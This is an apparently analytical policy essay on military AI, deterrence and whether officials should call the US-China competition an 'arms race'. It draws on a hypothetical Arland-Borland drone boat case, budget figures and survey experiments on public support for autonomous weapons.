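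Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over a rival's seemingly harmless research. But they also argue that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Erica Lonergan of Columbia University (2025) compares AI to electricity, which improves many weapons and procedures without being a weapon, and expects it to have no single effect on deterrence. Autonomy might make a threat more believable if the rival can see what the weapon does. It could also ruin the reassurance that accompanies the threat if the rival suspects that nobody can call the machines back. Lonergan also doubts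 that states can easily deter each other from developing superintelligence, because they would struggle to specify which capability they were forbidding or to notice when a rival came close to it.

The evidence favours Burdette and his co-authors on war, at least between nuclear powers, but even if war is unlikely, rivals may still be very likely to build more weapons. Calling a weapon "decisive" is also still risky because leaders act on what they believe, which is why Mueller advises a government ahead of an insecure rival not to oversell AGI. The same reasoning applies to drones. If Arland calls its drones decisive and they turn out to be ordinary, it will have provoked Borland for nothing. If they really could be decisive, it will have warned Borland early, since factories and armed forces usually need years to turn an idea into a working force.

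Officials only partly control these beliefs. Mueller concedes that the US government has little influence compared with AI companies, which have a strong incentive to make dramatic claims to attract investment. A defence ministry can at least avoid repeating a supplier's advertising.

### Whether modest claims weaken deterrence

A minister may object that playing down Arland's boats could encourage an attack, because Borland may conclude that a raid on Karsund would succeed.

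The minister can answer this by claiming only a limited purpose for the boats and expressing confidence that they can achieve it. Suppose a successful raid would be worth 60 to Borland, and any raid would involve losses worth 20. With an even chance of success, Borland gains 10 on average, so it attacks. If the boats cut that chance to 25 percent, Borland loses 5 on average and does not attack. This is deterrence by denial, and it does not require Arland to claim that it leads or dominates anyone.

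Such a claim also does little to provoke a counter-programme. Boats that stay near the harbour can do little harm to a rival that keeps away, so *L* is only 10. Even if Borland were certain that the boats worked, with *q* at 0.5 its expected loss would be 5, well below the 15 that a counter-programme costs. Arland can therefore be quite firm about how well the boats defend the port.

Several RAND researchers tend towards the same view. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. Mueller observes elsewhere that most measures to protect data centres add little offensive power that could frighten a rival. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground while exposed to better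 sensors. His guess is informed, but it concerns land warfare, and an official would be unwise to treat it as settled for boats or drones.

But denial depends on attacks being costly to mount, as Mueller points out. If Borland can raid Karsund with expendable drones at a cost of 5 instead of 20, a 25 percent chance of success gives it an expected gain of 10 after costs, and Borland goes ahead. Arland may then have to threaten retaliation as well, but it can tie the threat to a particular act, such as an attack on the port, without boasting of general superiority.

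Allies may also ask for more than boats that never leave Karsund, which would not help an island partner 200 miles away. Arland would then have to describe some other force that could help the island hold out. "We will help the island resist a landing" is still a claim of denial, but Borland has more reason to worry about forces that can travel that far.

A state can be modest about its weapon and still be specific. Sarah Kreps, the political scientist whose essay opens the 2025 collection, argues that the greater danger may be a long period when states cannot tell what their rivals' AI can do. Kreps was writing about AGI, but a minister who says only that the boats are "one small part of our defences" would leave Borland similarly unsure of what the boats can do.

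### Claiming more than the tests have shown

Every claim so far assumes that the minister knows how well the boats work. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, considers what happens when a government claims that its weapons are more reliable than they are. He imagines a naval blockade of autonomous weapons that fire on any foreign vessel within a certain distance. Sacks considers the blockade most stable when the weapons work predictably and the approaching fleet knows it, because both sides then understand where the danger begins. If the weapons work but the fleet doesn't know it, the fleet's commander has to gamble on whether they will fire.

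Sacks calls it a "Tripwire Bluff" when the fleet believes in the weapons but they are untested or have given inconsistent results. The bluff works only until the other side learns the truth. A rival that begins to doubt the weapons has a reason to escalate and find out whether they work. If it does, the defender must back down or rely on machines that may fail to fire or may fire at the wrong ship.

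A state can also overstate what its autonomous weapons can do without meaning to, because, as Sacks notes, combat often falls outside the conditions in which they were tested. An enemy might also tamper with the software. Arland's minister, for example, could sincerely promise that the boats will stop any raid because they have done so in every test at Karsund, even though those tests took place on calm mornings.

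Arland's bluff can also backfire if Borland believes it, because Borland may respond by starting a counter-programme. Arland would then have provoked Borland into sending real weapons into the strait, and its own weapons might not work against them.

Sacks concludes that open testing deters better than secrecy because a rival that can watch a weapon perform has less to guess about. He admits that foreign intelligence services watch the tests too, and he thinks China might infer from one impressive demonstration that the United States was hiding something better. In that case, an honest display could raise *p* further than the minister intended. Sacks also allows that an enemy might hold back because it cannot predict what an autonomous weapon will do, but he would rather governments reveal a reliable one. He bases his framework on reasoned scenarios and did not test it on past crises.

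Arland could apply the idea by publishing a test result instead of an adjective. For example, it could announce, "In 30 trials at Karsund, in daylight and calm water, the boats stopped 27 of the 30 craft sent against them." If Arland invites foreign naval officers to watch, Borland can check part of this for itself. But Borland's navy could also infer from the announcement that it should attack at night, in bad weather. Leaving out the conditions would hide that weakness, but readers would assume that the boats do as well in a storm, and the minister would be bluffing. Until the boats have passed harder trials, Arland can say that they are still in testing and leave out the score.

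## Deciding whether to call the competition an arms race

Arland's minister may also want to justify the boats by saying that the country is in an arms race with Borland. That is a factual claim about both countries' spending, and it could be wrong. It is also race framing, which describes the rivalry as a contest that one state wins and the other loses. Borland may act on that description even if it is inaccurate.

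### Whether the phrase is accurate

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. His paper *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) gives two reasons not to call the competition in AI an arms race. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across many industries, so countries adopt it mostly for purposes other than weapons. The second is that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race.

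Scharre took the spending test from Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined how fast military spending has to grow to count as an arms race, excluding growth with domestic causes. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

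The first reason does little to help a minister who is announcing armed drone boats. James Lewis gives the same reason in writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that AI "is not an arm". That is true of software that schedules repairs, but an armed drone boat is a weapon, and Borland can count the boats as it would count missiles.

The second reason conflates size and growth. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is growth of about 31 percent a year, well above Wallace's threshold, but the sum was still a tiny part of the defence budget. (It is also far below the $5 billion estimated for 2020, which suggests that people count AI spending very differently.) Fast growth from a small base doesn't prove much either. Arland is going from no armed boats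 to 40, so its percentage growth can't be calculated.

The Pentagon has since asked for far more, requesting $54.6 billion for the autonomous warfare group in the 2027 fiscal year. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) calculates this as an increase of 24,070 percent. That figure greatly exaggerates the change, because a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings all of the department's work on uncrewed systems together for the first time. Part of the increase is therefore money that was previously budgeted elsewhere. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) gives a fairer comparison: officials sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026 and $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" in 2027. The second category is somewhat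 wider, but logistics alone can hardly explain a fourfold rise. The group's money would make up 3.6 percent of the total $1.5 trillion request.

Congress seems unlikely to provide most of the group's money. Only $1 billion of it was in the regular budget, and the rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate's draft spending bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The $6.2 billion is about 0.6 percent of the bill, but the true share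 is higher because the draft lists some other drones under the individual services.

Wallace's test concerned total military spending rather than one kind of weapon. *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the full American request is 42 percent larger than this year's budget, which implies that this year's budget is about $1.06 trillion. Senator Chris Coons expects the final figure to be closer to $1 trillion, according to *Coons: Congress 'Out Of Time' To Do Reconciliation* (Beinart, 2026). In that case, total spending would grow little, if at all. Some of the pressure on the budget is also unrelated to China. Rogers wanted any smaller bill to cover the shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran.

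China's official defence budget rose 7 percent in 2026, to about $277 billion, according to AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). That is between Wallace's normal rate and his arms-race rate. The official figure is too low, however. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* compares the official budget for 2025, about $246.5 billion, with outside estimates of $335.5 billion and $341 billion. The 7 percent growth rate still holds if unreported spending grows at the same pace as the official budget, but outsiders can't be sure that it does. The total also doesn't show how much goes to autonomous weapons, so Arland's minister can't use it for the test that matters most to them.

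The Pentagon has asked for spending on one kind of weapon to grow at an arms-race pace, but Congress has so far offered much less, and comparable Chinese figures are missing. A minister who says "there is an AI arms race" is therefore claiming more than the figures support. Scharre's flat denial has also become harder to defend for drones, though he repeated it in October 2025, when he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI took up roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget. As Scharre notes, other scholars set different thresholds for an arms race, and some set none. On a looser definition, the drone build-up might qualify, provided that the two countries are responding to each other. They may instead be responding to the war in Ukraine, which an American general cited when he explained the 2027 request.

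### How the phrase could make itself true

A false claim about an arms race might become true because people believed it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the story of a race as a danger separate from those of an actual race. They warned of pressure to cut corners on safety and governance, and of a higher risk of conflict. Heather Roff argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that the arms-race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cite Roff's essay for the more practical complaint that the phrase obscures which uses of AI deserve priority and how a country could shape the rules for them.

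The feared sequence has five links, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Link | Argued or observed? |
|---|---|
| Officials and the public come to believe there is a race | Partly observed |
| Fear of losing leads them to hurry testing | Argued |
| The rivals cooperate less | Mostly argued, with a few anecdotes |
| Both sides visibly build up their forces | Observed, but the cause is disputed |
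| Each side treats the other's build-up as proof of the race | Observed in the United States |

People certainly describe the competition as an arms race, and experiments have tested how this language affects public opinion. It is much less clear whether it changes what defence ministries believe, since their intelligence services tell them what a rival is building.

Scharre's main worry is hurried testing. In a 2019 *Foreign Affairs* article, summarised by CNAS (2019), he argued that the real danger was rushed, unsafe systems rather than falling behind. His best-documented example is the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors. The programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and in April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than finishing the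 tests. However, the time pressure came from a budget rather than a rival, and the aircraft had nothing to do with AI.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a formal model, predicts that the weaker of two states will gamble on a risky technology to gain an advantage if the two are bitterly hostile and it is not far behind. If they are only moderately hostile, or the weaker state is far behind, it holds back unless it catches up. If so, race language would do the most harm between hostile, closely matched rivals. Armed forces also have their own reasons to test, because they want weapons that work and obey orders. Scharre grants this, but he doesn't think being slow makes a bureaucracy safe. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first deployment and still went into production before its first test flight.

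The evidence on cooperation is mostly anecdotal. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan was published, and one Chinese participant said that it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, Transformer reports. That is the effect critics fear, but the remark is one person's impression of one meeting. Race language has not stopped governments from talking. The same article mentions that the two governments were considering official talks on AI in 2026, and government experts in Geneva agreed on a description of autonomous weapons in September.

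The build-up is easy to observe. At its military parade in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous jets built to fly beside piloted ones. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, says that in Washington this seemed to confirm China's ambitions at American expense. Seven months after the parade, the Pentagon asked for its $54.6 billion. The order of events fits the theory, but both governments might have bought the same drones even if nobody had said "arms race". A build-up can also seem to confirm a race that isn't there, as Americans found with the "missile gap".

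The process can happen without every link. Arland could test its boats thoroughly, keep talking to Borland and still buy 400 boats because it believed it was in a race. Borland would see them and draw its own conclusion. This shorter route is the ordinary security dilemma, and it doesn't depend on the two links with the weakest evidence. It also makes the effect of the phrase "arms race" harder to identify, because Borland would notice 400 boats whatever language Arland used.

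The phrase could still change a close decision. In the earlier calculation, a plainly described weapon left Borland with an expected loss of 10, less than the 15 that a counter-programme would cost. Suppose the word "race" raises Borland's estimate of the chance of coercion from 50 to 80 percent, because a race has a loser. The expected loss rises to 16, and Borland starts the programme. These numbers are invented, and a government far from the threshold would not change its decision over one word.

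### The case for saying it

Officials who speak of an arms race can often point to a real build-up. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes an analysis of thousands of the Chinese military's procurement requests by CSET researchers Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul. They found that the military was testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, drone swarms and target selection. China's forces appear to prefer quick, cheap experiments to waiting for a breakthrough. A minister who hid such information to avoid causing alarm would mislead the legislators who decide the budget. Arming is also not always a mistake. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that competing is sometimes the rational choice even if the rival will arm in response.

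Urgent language also helps officials who are trying to move a slow institution. Will Roper, then in charge of buying weapons for the US Air Force, wrote in 2020 that "our nation must wake up fast". Scharre has some sympathy for such officials, who don't want to describe the technology as immature while they are pushing what he calls a "slow-moving and sclerotic bureaucracy". Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington one can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. One sign of movement is a proposal by senators for a new robotic warfare command under a four-star general, described in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026).

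The 2027 budget, however, gives little support to the idea that urgent language secures reliable funding. After years of race talk, the Pentagon made its largest request ever for drones, but put nearly all of the autonomous warfare group's share into a reconciliation bill that Congress is unlikely to pass. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that progress on drones and other priorities depends on steady yearly increases, and that "one-time infusions of cash" are not enough. *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that if the bill failed, the department could give up some of its most expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones. The department would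 then have to decide its priorities, and calling the competition an arms race does not help it do so.

Arland's minister can create urgency by stating a fact, such as "Borland has put 60 armed drone boats to sea since March, and Karsund has no defence against them". This gives legislators a reason to act this year. Unlike "We are in an arms race", it also lets them tell when Arland has done enough.

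### Who gains from it at home

Lewis thinks that people who declare an arms race usually want something, such as more spending or an advantage over the politicians in office. Companies that sell to the military have an obvious interest in doing so. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive says that either America or its adversaries will "own AI", won contracts worth up to $10 billion. These companies may well believe what they say, and the contracts don't prove that the language won them. But in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had launched a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed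 billions to keep up, and an American official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Other companies use the race to argue against regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many similar statements. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that state laws could weaken national security, and Google wanted federal law to override them. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI said that America would lose the race without it. The House of Representatives passed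 the ban in 2025, but it did not become law.

Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing. China's leaders call AI a strategic technology, and in 2023 the government dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but it kept strict content rules and mandatory security assessments. Abiri admits that the evidence about motives is circumstantial because China's internal debates are closed. Abiri also doubts that giving up safety rules for speed would secure a lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country that did this might stay ahead for less than a year.

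Race framing has been used to argue for restrictions as well as deregulation. Anthropic has cited the rivalry with China in asking for tighter export controls on chips, but Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology. The Biden administration used the race to justify restricting exports, while some of President Trump's advisers have used it to justify spreading American technology as widely as possible. These examples come from an article in Transformer, whose main funder also paid for some of the groups that shaped Biden's policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the article, so it isn't an independent check on the 2018 warning.

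When a defence ministry uses the phrase at home, it can give its suppliers an argument for less testing. If Arland's minister declares an arms race, for example, the company that builds the boats can quote the minister when it asks to skip the winter trials.

### How common the framing has been

*Mainframes* (2020), one of two CSET studies that counted race framing, searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, *Foreign Affairs* and Defense One, an American defence news site. It looked for what it called the competition frame, which included "arms race" but also phrases such as "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". More and more articles used the frame, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. Most used it to explain the world, while a growing share used it to call for change or criticised it. In the United States, the people who used it to call for change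 came mainly from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, they were most often linked to the French and Russian governments.

The second study from CSET covered more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and compared four frames: competition, "killer robots", an economic gold rush and a world without work. In 2020 the competition frame appeared about as often as the other three combined. General news outlets had converged on it, while specialist outlets had become more varied. But more than 95 percent of the articles used none of the four frames, often because they were plain financial reporting.

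Both counts stop before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so they don't measure today's debate. OpenAI's 2025 submission on the White House's AI plan uses the frame heavily, mentioning China more than 30 times and citing it in support of every policy proposal.

### What to say instead

"Competition" is the obvious substitute for "arms race". It is accurate, and it covers trade, research and weapons without implying that one side must lose everything. But it is vague, because Borland can't tell from the word what Arland is competing for. It is also a smaller change than it looks, since CSET's researchers would have counted "AI competition" under the same heading as "arms race".

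Scharre now prefers "adoption competition". He thinks success depends on learning to use the technology well, as it did with tanks and aircraft, rather than on getting it first or spending the most. The term fits an office learning to use AI for logistics. It suits armed boats less well, because it makes fielding them sound like the goal, and a rival could take it as a promise to deploy quickly. Scharre still warns of an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates more of its decisions to keep up with the other until people can no longer control the fighting. That phrase names a specific danger, but journalists are likely to quote only "arms race".

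Verity Harding of Cambridge University suggests the Space Race as a better comparison, because diplomacy turned that rivalry into a framework of rules. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes her objection that AI has no finish line. That objection also applies to the Space Race, which most people remember as a contest that America won by reaching the Moon. The economist Diane Coyle, in Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), prefers to call AI a general-purpose technology. She argues that the arms-race metaphor harms countries other than the United States and China by making their choices look like picking a side. Her term is a good one for Arland's economy minister, but a defence minister who used it to introduce 40 armed boats would sound evasive.

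"Security dilemma" is probably the most accurate label, and Scharre recommended it to analysts in 2021. But few voters know the term, and it implies that Arland's purchases are part of the problem, which ministers are reluctant to say. Arland's minister could describe the situation without a label: "Both countries are buying armed drone boats, and each purchase worries the other. We are buying 40 to protect Karsund." This is less dramatic, so it might not persuade a hesitant legislator, and an opposition politician may call it weak. But Borland can check it against what Arland buys, and the minister won't have to withdraw it if Borland's next budget is smaller.

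## How race language changes public support, and how to test a draft

Arland's minister may reject the plain statement about 40 boats because "We are in an arms race" sounds more likely to win over voters. The ministry could test that with a survey before the speech. Researchers have studied public support for autonomous weapons since 2013, but the experiments closest to such a survey varied the arguments people read or the facts about a rival, not the phrase "arms race".

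### How the experiments began

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked Americans how they felt about autonomous weapons and had them explain their answers in their own words. Most respondents opposed the weapons, including most of the military personnel. Horowitz later asked a similar question of people who were easy to recruit, not a cross-section of the country, and gave some of them reasons to approve. Among those given no reasons, 48 percent were opposed and 38 percent were in favour. Support rose among people who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives.

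Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had tested only arguments in favour of autonomous weapons, and that nobody in his survey read about robots that malfunction or kill civilians. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He said he left out a version describing them as worse, since Carpenter's own survey had already shown that most people started out opposed.

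Horowitz also argued that most people know little about these weapons, so their opinions depend on how politicians describe them. He noted, correctly, that if two groups read texts that differ in only one piece of wording, any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from that wording, whatever other biases the question contains. Any test of a draft relies on this. But Carpenter's objection matters to a minister too, because a test that includes only favourable wording shows how a statement would do if no opponent replied to it.

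### Arguments about a race that everyone had heard of

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for an experiment on the AI arms race, published in 2019. Everyone first read that "leading analysts believe" an AI arms race between the United States and China is beginning. A control group of 510 people read nothing more, while the other three groups, of about 500 each, read one further message.

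The nationalist message called for more investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a leaked memo by an American security official. The risk message warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war. The common-humanity message repeated this warning word for word, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking's fear of autonomous weapons and his hope that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

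Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even at the cost of some advantages. GovAI's *Appendix B*, part of the survey report from the research group GovAI, gives the answers:

| Message after the opening sentence | Agree with investing more | Disagree with investing more | Agree with cooperating |
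|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| Risks of a race | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the risk message reduced agreement with more investment by 27 percent and the other messages did little. The 27 percent is the fall in an average score, while the share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree" and, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*, counted "don't know" as the overall average. The average score fell from about 0.61 to 0.45, which is a 27 percent fall when calculated from the unrounded scores. If they had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been about 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5 percent.

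Even this small effect may be partly due to chance. The common-humanity message contained the same warning but did not reduce agreement with investment. Perhaps Musk's remark made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled the warning, or the two groups differed by chance. Testing three messages on two statements takes six comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, six comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold could produce at least one false positive up to about a quarter of the time.

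The experiment also can't show what the phrase "arms race" does, because the control group read it too, and it appeared again in both of the statements that respondents judged. Zhang and Dafoe compared arguments among people who had all just read that a race was beginning. The nationalist message may have added nothing because the opening sentence had already persuaded anyone who was open to persuasion. The result suggests that a minister who has already declared a race would gain little by adding "we must stay ahead". It doesn't show how people would respond to a speech that never mentioned a race, because nobody in the survey read such a version.

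### When another country builds the weapons first

Americans are more likely to support developing autonomous weapons when asked to suppose that other countries have done so first. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, surveyed 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When asked to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53 percent were in support and 32 percent were opposed. Strong support roughly doubled, to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

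Vigers and Lall do not describe any random assignment, so the same people apparently answered both questions. Someone who has just opposed the weapons may take the second question as an invitation to reconsider, which could account for part of the 14-point rise. Nearly a third of Gallup's respondents still opposed the weapons on the second question, although the Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz as saying that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing the technology.

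*AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), an experiment with 2,500 Americans, also found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose among people who learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. The paper concludes that concern for security can override opposition to a taboo weapon. This explains the effect of rivals better than that of allies, whose weapons aren't a threat. People may also think a weapon is more acceptable if friendly countries are building it, or not want their own country to be left behind.

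News of competition did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. In an earlier survey, Zhang and Dafoe similarly found that support for investing in weapons was almost unrelated to support for cooperating (the correlation was −0.05). Arland's minister therefore need not assume that voters who back the boats would reject talks with Borland.

People in these two studies learned a fact, or a supposed fact, about what other countries were building, which is different from race framing. "Borland has put 60 armed drone boats to sea since March" is the kind of information that raised support, and it makes no claim about a race. The minister might gain most of the available support just by stating it. No experiment described here measured how much support "We are in an arms race" would add.

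Polls tend to find less support when the question doesn't mention a rival, though they differ in other ways too. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* reports that only 24 percent of Americans supported using lethal autonomous weapons in war. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a February poll by the Washington think tank ITIF, found that just 21 percent wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. But it also offered the option of research without deployment, which 49 percent chose. Gallup's 39 percent may include many people who would have taken that option, so a ministry can make support look higher by leaving it out.

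### Evidence from outside the United States

Most of this research is American. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025), for example, reports three experiments on how a weapon's level of autonomy affects support, trust and blame. But *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues) reports an experiment run in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The researchers varied what people read about the risk that a weapon would hit the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

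Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, reports that information about the risk had similar effects in all four countries, while the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall. The finding about the enemy's identity is a useful check on the idea that naming a hostile state automatically raises support. It doesn't contradict Gallup, because Rosendorf and colleagues varied who the enemy was, while Gallup asked about what other countries were building.

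Another international survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), was observational, meaning that everyone answered the same questions. It surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. That system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The question called it a "defense system", and a weapon described as offensive might have been rated lower.

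Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The security dilemma may explain this, since people who think AI is dangerous may want their own country to have it because they expect adversaries to use it. Or people who see AI as powerful may give high ratings to both its risks and its uses. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. Still, a minister can't count on warnings about AI to make voters more cautious about weapons.

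Only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was among people within each country. But feelings about particular rivals mattered in some countries and not in others. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. Trust in China made no clear difference in any of the nine countries. A phrase that works because of the rival it names could therefore affect two allied publics quite differently.

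### What the surveys can't tell a minister

These studies mostly measure whether people approve of weapons, and usually weapons that their own country might build. Americans who approve of American drones after hearing about Chinese ones tell us little about how Chinese people react when Washington announces its drones. Yet that second reaction is the one that could start an arms race. (Even then, a rival's public doesn't set its defence policy, and evidence on officers and legislators has to come from other studies.)

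Whether people support a programme is also different from how they expect a rival to respond. One voter in Arland may support the 40 boats and think Borland will hardly notice them, while another may oppose them because she is sure Borland will respond. If race language does harm, it probably does so by changing what each side expects of the other. In GovAI's survey, 766 people estimated how likely it was that a US–China AI arms race would affect large numbers of Americans within ten years, and the average answer was 60 percent. But this question was separate from the four messages, and here too respondents were first told that analysts believed a race was starting.

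Opinions may also have changed since the earlier surveys. In June 2026, 68 percent of American adults described themselves as very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60 percent a year earlier, according to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026). If Horowitz is right that descriptions matter most to people who know little, wording may have less effect now than in 2016. Officials therefore need to test a phrase to know how it affects support today.

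### Testing one phrase

GovAI's survey included a small test of this kind. Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 people whether a technology needed careful management, and randomly varied whether the question called it "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots". GovAI's *Appendix C* reports no detectable difference between the three. A word that officials debate for days may make no difference to the public.

Arland's ministry could write three versions of its announcement:

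| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Control | "Borland has put 60 armed drone boats to sea since March. Arland is buying 40 to protect its port of Karsund." |
| Competition | "Borland has put 60 armed drone boats to sea since March. In this competition, Arland is buying 40 to protect its port of Karsund." |
| Arms race | "Borland has put 60 armed drone boats to sea since March. In this arms race, Arland is buying 40 to protect its port of Karsund." |

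All three versions mention Borland's boats because that fact probably raises support on its own. If only the third mentioned them, the ministry would mistake the effect of the boats for the effect of the phrase. Comparing the second and third versions shows how support differs between "competition" and "arms race". The first version shows whether the announcement needs either phrase. Each person should read only one version, chosen at random, because people who see two will notice the difference and may guess what the ministry is testing.

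The questions that follow must not contain the phrase, or the control group will read it too. They should also not assume disputed claims. Carpenter cites work by Sarah Kreps on polls about drone strikes, which found more support when the questions assumed that the strikes were legal and effective. Even a question with a worthy aim can favour one answer by contrasting it with an alternative that few people would defend. In Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, a report on a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75 percent agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment "rather than being left entirely to AI systems".

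To find out what people expect as well as what they support, the ministry could ask about both sides:

- Should Arland buy the boats?
- How likely is Borland to order more armed boats in the next two years?
- How likely is Arland to buy more than 40?
- How likely is Arland to use its boats against Borland's ships outside Arland's own waters?
- How likely are the two countries to agree on a limit?

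For the four questions about likelihood, respondents could choose from bands like GovAI's, which run from "less than 5%" to "more than 95%". Suppose "arms race" raises support for the purchase but also makes people more likely to expect Arland to buy more than 40 boats. The minister would then have won support for a limited purchase by convincing voters that Arland will exceed the limit.

Before collecting any answers, the ministry should write down which question and which comparison matter most, and how it will treat "don't know", which about 13 percent of people answered in GovAI's arms-race experiment. Five questions, each with two comparisons against the control, make ten comparisons, and the risk that at least one shows an effect by chance can reach 40 percent. An official who likes the phrase will be tempted to pick out the one favourable result.

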